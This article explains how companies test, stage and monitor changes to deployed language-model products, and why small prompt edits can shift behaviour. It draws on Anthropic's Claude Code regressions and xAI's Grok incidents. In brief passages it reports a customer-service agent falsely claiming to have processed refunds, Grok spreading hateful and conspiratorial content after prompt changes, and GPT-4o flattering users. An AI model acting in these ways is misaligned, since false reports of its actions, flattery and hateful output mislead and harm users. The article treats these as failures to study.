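# Testing and monitoring changes to language-model systems in live use, and why small prompt edits can have wide effects

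## How is a change to a language-model system tested and released?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies build products on these models, such as customer-service assistants, coding tools and search engines that reply in full sentences, and keep changing the products for as long as they sell them. Any change can cause a regression, a loss of quality or safety, often in something the developer didn't mean to change. To guard against regressions, developers test a change in stages, release it to more users as their confidence grows, and keep monitoring it after everyone has it.

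### The parts of a deployed system

The model at the centre of the product is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that its maker sets during training. Ordinary product work doesn't change the weights, but developers edit everything around them from week to week. The system prompt holds the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, such as what the assistant is for, what tone to take and what it must never promise. The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and keeps the history of the conversation. Tools are programs the model can call, for instance to look up an order. Many systems also search a store of documents, such as help pages, and paste the best matches into the input. Developers can also adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and reasoning effort,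 which controls how much working-out a model does before it answers. A model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until it finishes the job, is called an agent.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing which tests to rerun after a change, lists the model, the prompts, the settings, the surrounding program logic and the external tools as levels at which a regression can start. Changes outside the model can have large effects. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents try to repair 500 real software faults, ten times for each configuration. One model, Devstral-2, repaired 63.5% of them in a minimal harness and 34.9% in a more elaborate one. Another, DeepSWE-preview, went from 20.4% to 31.4% when the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 1 and changed nothing else, though a smaller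 temperature change made no detectable difference to Devstral-2. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to a reasoning-effort default, a harness bug and a system-prompt line, and reports that the underlying model service was unaffected.

A system can also drift when its developers change nothing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that model providers release new versions and document collections change over time.

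### One edit, stage by stage

In an invented example, an online shop runs an assistant that handles questions about deliveries, returns and refunds. Customers find it long-winded, so a developer adds "Keep answers under 60 words" to the system prompt. The new line does not mention refunds, postage or when to hand a customer over to a human. The usual stages of testing and release are ordered roughly by how many customers would suffer if the line were a mistake, from fewest to most.

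The team first runs an offline evaluation, which tests the assistant on stored inputs to check whether it still does what it did before. No live users are involved, so nobody outside the company is put at risk. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that a test suite for this purpose have a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop indicates something has broken. It suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple cases taken from real failures.

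In replay, the team runs recordings of real conversations through the new version to see how it would have answered. Fin's *Why not just ship it*, an account by the makers of a customer-service agent, describes running a few thousand past conversations through both the current version and the candidate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations. Replay still poses no risk to customers, but the customer in a recording cannot react to a new answer. The shop might learn that its shorter answers leave out who pays for return postage, but it would not learn whether customers mind the omission.

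In shadow mode, the new version runs on live requests, but customers see only the old version's answers. The operator learns how the edit behaves on current requests, how fast it runs and what it costs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* proposes shadow mode for high-risk uses such as clinical software, where staff would at first record the outputs without acting on them. Customers are safe as long as the test harness keeps the new version from taking real actions with its tools. Otherwise, if the assistant can issue refunds, both versions could refund the same customer.

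A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users first, so the team can look for serious faults while only those users are at risk. A change to Fin may start at 0%, running without users seeing it, then go to 1%, then higher, with health checks at each step. With a small share, only common faults show up quickly. If the shop sends 1% of its 20,000 daily conversations to the new version, a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand has about an 18% chance of occurring on the first day.

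To find out whether the edit helps, the shop needs an A/B test, which assigns customers at random to the old or the new version and compares the outcomes. The test needs enough customers to tell a real difference from luck. Fin's main outcome is the share of conversations that its agent resolves. The company also tracks guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if a change improves other results, and it refuses to release anything that it knows will increase invented answers. During a test, as many as half of the customers may spend days or weeks with the worse version. The term "A/B test" is used loosely. *RAGOps* (2025), a paper on systems that retrieve documents, defines A/B testing as deployment to "a small, but representative subset of users", which comes close to a canary release. The two have different purposes, and only an A/B test requires random assignment.

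Full release exposes every customer to the change, including those whose problems were too rare to show up in the test. From then on the shop relies on monitoring, which includes alarms for speed and errors, and samples of live conversations that are read by people and scored by graders (models used to score or label another model's outputs). *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) phrases the question for this stage as "Is it still right, and what changed?" Monitoring finds a fault only after customers have met it. The team can then correct the change, deliberately accept its effects, or roll back to the previous version. Deleting one line from a prompt is easy, but it does not cancel a refund that the assistant has already promised.

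Teams merge and skip stages depending on what they are changing. Fin puts even a one-line prompt edit through replay, an A/B test and a monitored release. Gretz and colleagues, who write for companies running models on their own machines, devote a stage to working out how much hardware the traffic needs.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

An ordinary software test gives a program a fixed input and treats any difference between the output and the one correct result as a fault. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, argues that language-model applications violate nearly every assumption behind this procedure.

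Testing is difficult partly because many answers can be acceptable. "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" and "Expect delivery on Tuesday" serve the customer equally well, but a test that compares characters will reject one of them. Developers therefore use looser rules, graders and human readers, which make errors too. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher found several defects in the test, including a rule that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the defects were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Graders are also inconsistent. Fin finds that the same grader sometimes gives different verdicts when it reads the same answer twice.

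Part of the specification is unwritten, since no developer lists everything a good answer should contain. Much of the time this does no harm, because the model meets the unstated requirements anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task, and checked the outputs against all of them. In 41.1% of cases the models, mostly from 2024, met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. But when the provider updated the model, compliance was nearly twice as likely to drop sharply for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o, released within three months of its predecessor, was 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. Writing every requirement into the prompt would not fully solve this, because accuracy on the stated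 requirements fell by as much as 19% as the list grew.

Mentioning return postage in the invented shop is a requirement of this kind. The old version did it although neither the prompt nor the test suite required it, so the new line can remove it without failing a test. In a real case from 2024, Fin's developers let the agent read the whole conversation instead of a summary. This looked like an obvious improvement, but the agent began telling customers that it had processed refunds when it had no means of doing so. A grader that checked answers against their sources flagged the problem before release, and the developers needed about two months to produce a version worth releasing.

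### The noise floor

Unlike ordinary software, a language-model system can give different answers to the same input. Temperature accounts for part of this variation, but some remains even at temperature 0, when the model always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to rounding and varying batch sizes. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines, 1,000 identical requests at temperature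 0 produced 80 distinct answers. After its engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Agents magnify the effect because each step feeds the next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Across ten runs of an identical configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably narrow the gap. Results on individual tasks varied more than total scores. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times, so it solved more than a third of the tasks on some attempts but not others. On office-software work, *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one agent's scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 across repeated runs, although the researchers reset the software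 to the same state each time.

The noise floor is how much results vary when nothing has been changed. For a fixed suite of *N* pass-or-fail tasks, if task *i* passes with probability *p*ᵢ and the tasks succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of the overall pass rate is √(Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / *N*. It is largest when every task has a 50% chance of passing, at 2.2 percentage points for 500 tasks and 7.1 for 50. Comparing one run of the old version with one run of the new multiplies this standard deviation by √2, because both runs are noisy. With 50 such tasks, two equally good versions will differ by ten points or more about a third of the time. If each of the 50 tasks passes 98% of the time, the standard deviation of a single run falls to 2 points, which is one reason to build regression suites from tasks that the system almost always gets right.

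A team can measure how much its scores vary by chance by running the old version several times and comparing the results. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 in a single run, and most of the lead came from one task. Over three runs each, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task disappeared. Jarmak gives no credit for a difference smaller than the local run-to-run spread. By the same reasoning, one failed test case is weak evidence of a regression. An average over the whole suite can hide a group of cases that has become worse, so Muse and colleagues look for regressions in groups of related cases.

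### Where the methods came from

Website engineers worked out most of these stages before language models existed. In early 2008, Facebook's engineers prepared a chat service for about 70 million users with what they called a "dark launch", in which ordinary pages connected to the new chat servers and simulated sending messages without showing anything on the screen. According to a timeline from the engineers' slides, which ProcessOne (2025) reproduces, the dark launch began in February and the full release followed on 23 April. The dark launch was a precursor of shadow mode, but it tested whether the servers could handle the load, not the quality of the output. For the later stages, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) cites Schermann and colleagues (2018) on canary releases as standard practice and Kohavi and colleagues (2013) on controlled experiments with live traffic. It adds that this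 literature judged releases by user engagement and system measurements. A shop couldn't use either to check whether an answer about refunds was true.

The idea that a small change might have wide effects also predates language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which describes the upkeep of machine-learning products at Google, states the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, when a model makes predictions from many input signals, a shift in the typical values of one signal may change the weight the model gives to all the others. Adding or removing a signal can do the same. The paper extends the principle to settings, data selection and "essentially every other possible tweak".

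The principle applies to prompts only by analogy. In the 2015 example, the weights change because engineers retrain the model. Editing a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so any wider effects must arise another way, but they can still occur. When Commey added generic rules to the prompt of a small model that answered questions from documents, the number of cases passing a check on citations and content fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. However, Sculley and colleagues wrote only that the other weights "may" change, and a small change in temperature had no measurable effect on Devstral-2.

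## What happened when small changes went wrong in real products?

Anthropic and xAI have each publicly explained how changes to a working product made it worse. Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent that programmers run on their own files, lost quality in ways that took weeks to identify. The damage to xAI's Grok was visible to anyone within hours, because the chatbot replies to posts on the social network X.

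### Claude Code, March and April 2026

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Some users found that the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the loss worth accepting. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on the default. On 6 April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team was still defending medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users in a Hacker News discussion titled *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. Anthropic reversed the change the next day, 34 days after making it.

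The caching fault came from an attempt to reduce the usage consumed by long sessions. A model has to process the whole conversation at every turn, so Anthropic caches the processed text and discards it when the user is inactive. When someone came back after an hour, the entire history had to be processed again and counted against their usage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports Cherny's extreme case, a session of 900,000 tokens in which the next message would use up a significant part of the user's allowance. From 26 March, Anthropic meant Claude Code to trim such a history once, when the user returned, by clearing the model's old reasoning. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn and left only the latest block. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it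 forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast.

This change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check single pieces of a program), end-to-end tests (which check the whole) and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. One, a message-queuing experiment that ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, made the fault hard to reproduce. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and unintentionally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix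 on 10 April, 15 days after the change went live. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had the relevant code repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6.

Only the last of the three changes was a prompt edit. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that began "Length limits: keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and capped final answers at 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression in the evaluations it ran. Anthropic found the problem while investigating the earlier complaints, when it ran ablations (removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each) on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.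 Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, after four days.

### Why three changes looked like one decline

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March. At first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

| Period in 2026 | Changes in force | Users who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower default effort | Those who kept the default |
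| 26 March–6 April | Lower default effort, caching fault | Those who kept the default, and those who returned to idle sessions |
| 7–10 April | Caching fault | Those who returned to idle sessions |
| 11–15 April | None of the three | None |
| 16–20 April | Word limits | Those using Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6 |

A programmer who always chose high effort would have had no trouble before 26 March. From then until the word limits began on 16 April, they would have had trouble only when returning from a long break. Another who worked in short sessions on the default setting would have seen quality drop in early March, recover on 7 April and perhaps drop again on 16 April. Taken together, their complaints would have looked like a vague decline with no clear starting date.

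Some people in the Hacker News discussion described a steep fall in quality, while others, who broke their work into small, carefully specified steps, had noticed no change. InfoQ reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing straight away. The audit could confirm that the agent's behaviour had changed but not why, since either lower effort or lost reasoning could plausibly produce that pattern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that Anthropic's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit".

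### The size of the loss and its reach

The 3% figure is easy to overstate. It comes from one evaluation in a broader set, and Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give its number of tasks or say whether 3% means percentage points or a share of the earlier score. The company also says that the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same words might do less harm in a different prompt. InfoQ's summary describes the result as a "3% quality drop", which is broader than anything Anthropic reports measuring. Single runs of two identical systems can also differ by three points, even on 500 tasks. Similar drops on two models are better evidence than a drop on one, but it is hard to say how much better without knowing the spread between runs.

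Nolan cites two outside measurements, but neither isolates the effect of the word limits. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completion rates. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the much older Opus 4.1.

The number of people a change reaches is separate from how badly it affects each of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers give an agent a million tasks a day. An instruction that is in every session and lowers the success rate by three percentage points makes 30,000 more tasks fail. A fault that ruins half of the tasks in 2% of sessions makes 10,000 fail, though the people affected will probably complain much more. Anthropic has not published the real numbers. The word limits applied to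 Claude Code sessions on three models, including two that did not have the wordiness Anthropic was trying to correct. The caching fault affected only sessions that had been idle, and it reached even fewer people if the display change suppressed it for customers as well as staff.

### What Anthropic promised to change

Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue ablations. It has built tools for reviewing and auditing prompt edits, and has told its developers to apply edits meant for one model only to that model. Any change that might trade intelligence for another benefit will go through a wider set of evaluations, a "soak period" in which problems have time to appear, and a gradual release. Anthropic also says more of its staff will use the exact public version.

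These remedies suit the word limits best, because ablations and broader evaluations exposed the problem with them. They are less convincing for the other two changes. Staff using the public version might still have missed the caching fault, because the display change hid it in most command-line sessions there too. More evaluations would not have prevented the lower effort setting, because Anthropic had already seen the loss in its tests but misjudged how much users would mind.

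There is also a dispute about whether the prompt was fully repaired. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found brevity instructions still there after the announced removal, and treats this as independent confirmation. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", do not match the line Anthropic said it had removed, and may have come from other parts of the prompt.

### Grok, February to July 2025

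xAI blamed altered instructions for three public failures of Grok in 2025. In February, users discovered that its search instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI reversed it once users reported it, as The Decoder (2025) notes.

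On 14 May, Grok spent several hours inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim, into unrelated conversations, including one that VentureBeat cites about why business software is hard to replace. In a statement that VentureBeat reprints, xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the X reply bot. According to xAI, the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not disclose the wording of the edit or name the person who made it. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

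The July failure began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when xAI updated code upstream of the Grok bot and the update added a set of discarded instructions to Grok's input. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours, according to an explanation from xAI quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). KEYT, a local news station, reported that xAI froze the bot's account on X but that users could still talk to Grok in a private tab.

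xAI used ablations to find the responsible wording and blamed three instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect that tone in its response, and a third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". None of them mentions Hitler or Jews. By xAI's account, they led Grok to go along with hateful posts and to set aside its "core values" for the sake of an engaging reply.

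That explanation may be incomplete. PC Gamer reports that Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and later blamed "a system prompt regression". But on 12 July, in a post that Maginative reproduces, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both could be true, if the instructions brought out tendencies that the model had acquired in training. Engadget adds that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting from users, which imitation of hostile posts would not explain. PolitiFact reports that xAI had also made a deliberate edit a few days earlier, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI did not include that line among the three it blamed.

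Outsiders had little means of checking xAI's explanation that old code had added the "not afraid to offend" line. The programmer Simon Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find the line, which is consistent with that explanation but also means that the published prompts did not include everything Grok was receiving.

Deliberate prompt edits had more limited effects. The Decoder reports that, in tests by the New York Times, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the questions by 11 July. Its answers on social topics such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

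### Why one kind of fault ended sooner

Grok's replies on X are public, and one reply praising Hitler is enough to show that something is wrong. The May edit affected nearly every thread, so a trial on ten ordinary posts would probably have caught it. Catching the July problem might have required a test set that included hateful posts. Coding sessions are private, and a programmer whose task fails can't tell whether it would have succeeded under the previous prompt. A 3% loss shows up only when someone compares results on many tasks under both versions, using an evaluation that happens to be sensitive to it. Grok's May and July failures lasted hours, while the lower effort setting and the caching fault lasted weeks. The word limits lasted only four days, but by then Anthropic was already investigating other complaints.

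### What company accounts leave out

Companies usually publish explanations like these after the public has complained, as OpenAI did in 2025 when an update caused its GPT-4o model to flatter users. Edits that do similar damage unnoticed get no published explanation, and neither do the many edits that have little effect. These cases therefore show that prompt edits sometimes go wrong, but not how often.

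The company also decides which events its account includes. The complaint behind the Hacker News discussion alleged that the depth of the model's thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes took effect. Cherny questioned part of the analysis because Claude Code had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users, which could make the reasoning look absent in stored transcripts. But Cherny also said that a change on 9 February, which let the model set how long it thought, would have had an effect, and Anthropic's published account does not mention that change.

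Such an account also cannot establish why a company made a change. Some customers suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. The company acknowledged in a statement to Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, but said that the faults had specific technical causes, which it had fully documented. It has also said that it does not degrade its models on purpose.

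## Why can one line in a prompt alter behaviour it does not mention?

Editing one section of a system prompt can change behaviour covered by another, because a prompt has no barrier between its sections. A long prompt usually looks modular, with separate headings for tone, refunds and handing customers over to a human, so a developer who edits the section on tone may expect the handling of refunds to stay the same. That expectation is often reasonable in ordinary code, because a programming language can stop one function from changing another's variables. The lack of a barrier in prompts makes wide effects possible but doesn't show how common or large they are, and the explanations for them range from basic facts about models to guesses.

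### What a heading does inside the model

A model processes its whole input as one sequence of tokens. Through a calculation known as attention, each token collects information from the tokens before it. For token *i*, the model computes a score *s*ᵢⱼ for how relevant each earlier token *j* is, and converts the scores into weights:

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ)

The sum runs over every token up to and including *i*. An exponential is never zero, so every earlier token gets some weight. The weights add up to 1, so adding a token reduces the weight on the others. For example, two tokens with equal scores each get a weight of 0.5, and adding a third with the same score reduces each weight to a third. A model does this calculation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and repeats it in each layer.

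A heading only adds more tokens to the same sum. *Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls a heading "a writing convention, not a namespace boundary" (a namespace keeps the names in one part of a program separate from those in another). Headings can still help, because in many training documents a heading marks a change of subject. Some models limit certain layers to nearby tokens, but that limit depends on distance, not on headings.

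Text can influence only what comes after it. A line at the end of a system prompt can therefore affect how the model processes the customer's message and what it answers, but not how it processes the lines above.

### From possible influence to a changed answer

These facts about attention are well established, but they show only that an edit can reach the rest of the answer. The edit may carry too little weight to change the answer visibly. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the lack of isolation does not prove interference in any particular system. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) gives some direct evidence of a link. It puts a statement from an unrelated field, such as "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently", before a question and identifies attention heads whose attention to the statement coincides with weaker support for the correct answer. This accounts for part of the interference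 in very short prompts, but interference in a system prompt of several thousand words is harder to explain.

A length limit can have side effects even when the sections of a prompt don't interfere with each other. It makes the model leave something out, such as the return postage in the invented shop. It can also affect reasoning, because each token a model writes becomes input for the next, so a model that writes fewer steps has less to work from. The word limits in Claude Code may have done harm this way, but Anthropic reported only the lower score.

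Adding an instruction can also make a model follow the others less reliably. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) measures this with a meaningless text and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. The decline is well established, and Yang and colleagues saw something similar with product requirements. The cause is less clear, though contradictions between rules can't explain the GPT-4o mini result because the test's rules were independent.

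The most speculative step is that a model infers a general way of behaving from a specific rule. For instance, curt instructions may tend to accompany hasty work in the training text, so a model told to be brief might also check its work less. xAI gave a similar explanation for Grok's hateful posts in July 2025, attributing them to instructions about tone.

*MemToC* (2026) tests what models do when a tool's result conflicts with their own knowledge. One sentence in its prompt stated that the tool could not be called again and did not mention whether to trust it. When the experimenters removed that sentence, Llama 3.1 8B followed correct tool results 9.3 percentage points less often (95% interval 4.8 to 13.8). Its resistance to incorrect results did not detectably change. The sentence may have made the tool's answer seem final, but the experiment did not test for the cause.

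### A test on a job-scoring agent

Lin and Liu looked for side effects in career-ops, an open-source agent that scores job descriptions for a job-seeker. They measured its score, from 1 to 5, for how well the candidate's background matched each job. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, they ran each of 12 job descriptions three times under the original prompt and three times under each of three edited versions, for a total of 144 trials.

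One edit added an unrelated 200-line module for evaluating recipes. Another changed only the prompt's heading levels, emoji markers and section order. The main test added a "Professional Chef" category, with a note on judging culinary jobs, to a table the agent uses to recognise types of work. None of the 12 jobs was related to cooking.

The chef category raised the average score by 0.17 points, from 2.72 to 2.89, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.31. The recipe module lowered the average by 0.03 and the formatting edit lowered it by 0.08, but both intervals included zero. None of the edits changed the agent's recommendation for any job.

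The evidence for the 0.17-point shift is thin. Lin and Liu report an effect of 0.63 standard deviations across the 12 jobs, which gives *t* = 0.63 × √12 ≈ 2.18. An ordinary two-sided *t*-test requires 2.20 for significance at the 5% level, so whether the shift is significant depends on which reasonable method one chooses. The null results are also weak. The interval runs from −0.19 to +0.11 for the recipe module and from −0.25 to +0.08 for formatting, so either edit could have lowered scores by as much as the chef category appeared to raise them.

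The chef edit was also more closely connected to the score than it may seem. Lin and Liu chose this score as their main outcome because it depends most directly on the table they were editing. The row they added to that table was irrelevant to the score. The recipe module, which was separate from the table, had no detectable effect, even though attention could reach both the row and the module. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about definitions that several parts of a prompt share than about added text in general.

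It is also unclear how much a shift of this size matters. Lin and Liu argue that small shifts compound over thousands of decisions. If every score rose by 0.17, the ranking of jobs would stay the same, and only jobs near a cut-off would get a different recommendation. But only 8 of the 12 scores rose, so some reordering is possible. Each edit had only 36 trials. Finding no changed recommendations in 36 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 8%, and possibly a higher one because the trials repeat the same 12 jobs. The experiment covers one model and one system. Lin and Liu predict that the size of such effects will vary substantially between models, but they leave testing this to later work.

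### Generic rules that help one task and hurt another

Commey found much larger effects in two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The experiment compared a plain prompt with four that added general advice. One added a short wrapper about following instructions, another appended generic rules to the user's message, and a third used a full "improved" system prompt. The fourth gave general guidance but told the model to keep to any required format and to the supplied sources. The table gives the number of cases passed out of 30.

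| Task and model | Plain | Wrapper | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Guidance that preserves formats and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction, Llama | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Data extraction, Qwen | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Answers from documents, Llama | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Answers from documents, Qwen | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |

The generic rules that cut Qwen's passes on documents from 26 to 9 also raised its passes on extraction from 4 to 22, so a team that tested only extraction would have approved them. The drop on documents is too large to be explained by the small sample of 30 cases, since the 95% intervals for the two pass rates, 70–95% and 17–48%, don't overlap. Llama did slightly better on documents with the same rules, so the effect depended on the model as well as the wording. Both models scored lower on documents with guidance written to avoid conflicts,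 though these differences of three to five cases could be chance.

The checks were strict and mechanical. An extraction case failed if the model put anything around the required data, such as an explanation, which is why the plain prompt did so badly. A document case failed if the answer lacked a citation marker or an expected term, so Qwen's answers may have lost their citations more often than they became inaccurate. Commey wrote the prompts, tasks and checks, and ran each case once. The paper presents the results as a demonstration of how prompts can regress, not an estimate of how often they do.

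### The dispute over wording and format

Commey's rules added new demands, but other studies have tested edits that change only a prompt's wording or layout and keep its meaning. Early results showed large effects. Sclar and colleagues (2024) reported differences of up to 76 percentage points from formatting alone. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character separating worked examples in the prompt, such as a comma or a hash sign. Across 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, was 18 to 29 points for three small open models.

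GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?". The question mark was an extreme case, since the model's average over all the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Su and colleagues also found that on a dictionary-lookup task, separators that worked well directed more attention to the tokens needed for the answer.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods produce much of this variation. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When the scorer compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer option, the accuracy of the small model Gemma 2 on one science exam ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. A carefully built rule-based scorer for mathematics gave similarly stable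 results, so stable scoring doesn't require a model as the judge.

In two 2026 studies, automatic scorers misread answers that were not in the format they expected. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason step by step before answering, and accuracy on a science exam appeared to fall from about 80% to 14%. The scorer looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line. Two better ways of extracting the same answers recovered 94% and 102% of the loss. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that a Gemini Pro model put its answer in the requested tags only 46.9% of the time, so the checker often graded its reasoning instead.

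These are measurement errors for someone comparing how much models know, but they can be real faults in a product, especially when a program rather than a person reads the output. If the shop's software extracts the refund amount from between two tags, a correct amount without the tags will fail.

Better scoring doesn't remove the effect entirely. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, used a model as the grader and still found that rewording questions changed many answers, in both directions. The open model Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% under every rewording. A typical rewording does far less damage than the second figure suggests, because each problem had about 20 rewordings on average. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each of 21 versions right would get all of them right for only 34%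 of problems.

The two results are compatible, because an average can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of the answers, and correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions and varied for the other 27%.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found the same pattern in stronger models. They placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words before exam questions and sampled answers to each question repeatedly. GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. But on one benchmark, it became 10 points less likely to answer the worst-affected tenth of questions correctly, after correction for sampling noise. For GPT-5.4 the drop was 26 points. There was almost no correlation between models in which questions were affected, so a list of fragile cases from one model would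 be little use for another. These tests mostly ran with reasoning switched off, and allowing more reasoning reduced the instability but did not remove it.

The best evidence for stability comes from models that reason before they answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), eight such models answered 1,037 questions from the US law-school admission test under three very different prompts. One gave only the question, one described an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and one demanded only a single letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. The study established that every difference was within two percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but not for the two smallest models, whose results varied more.

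These results have limits too. A model that gets nearly everything right has little room to improve, and multiple-choice questions can't show when a correct answer omits something useful. The instruction to answer with a single letter restricted only the visible answer, so the models could still reason at length before giving it.

### A noise floor for edits

Rerunning an unchanged prompt shows how much its results vary by chance, but a trivial edit can change them more. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose genes for further study from identical data. For some models, two similar wordings produced lists with little overlap, even though each wording gave highly stable results when repeated. A developer who reran both versions could easily mistake the difference for an improvement.

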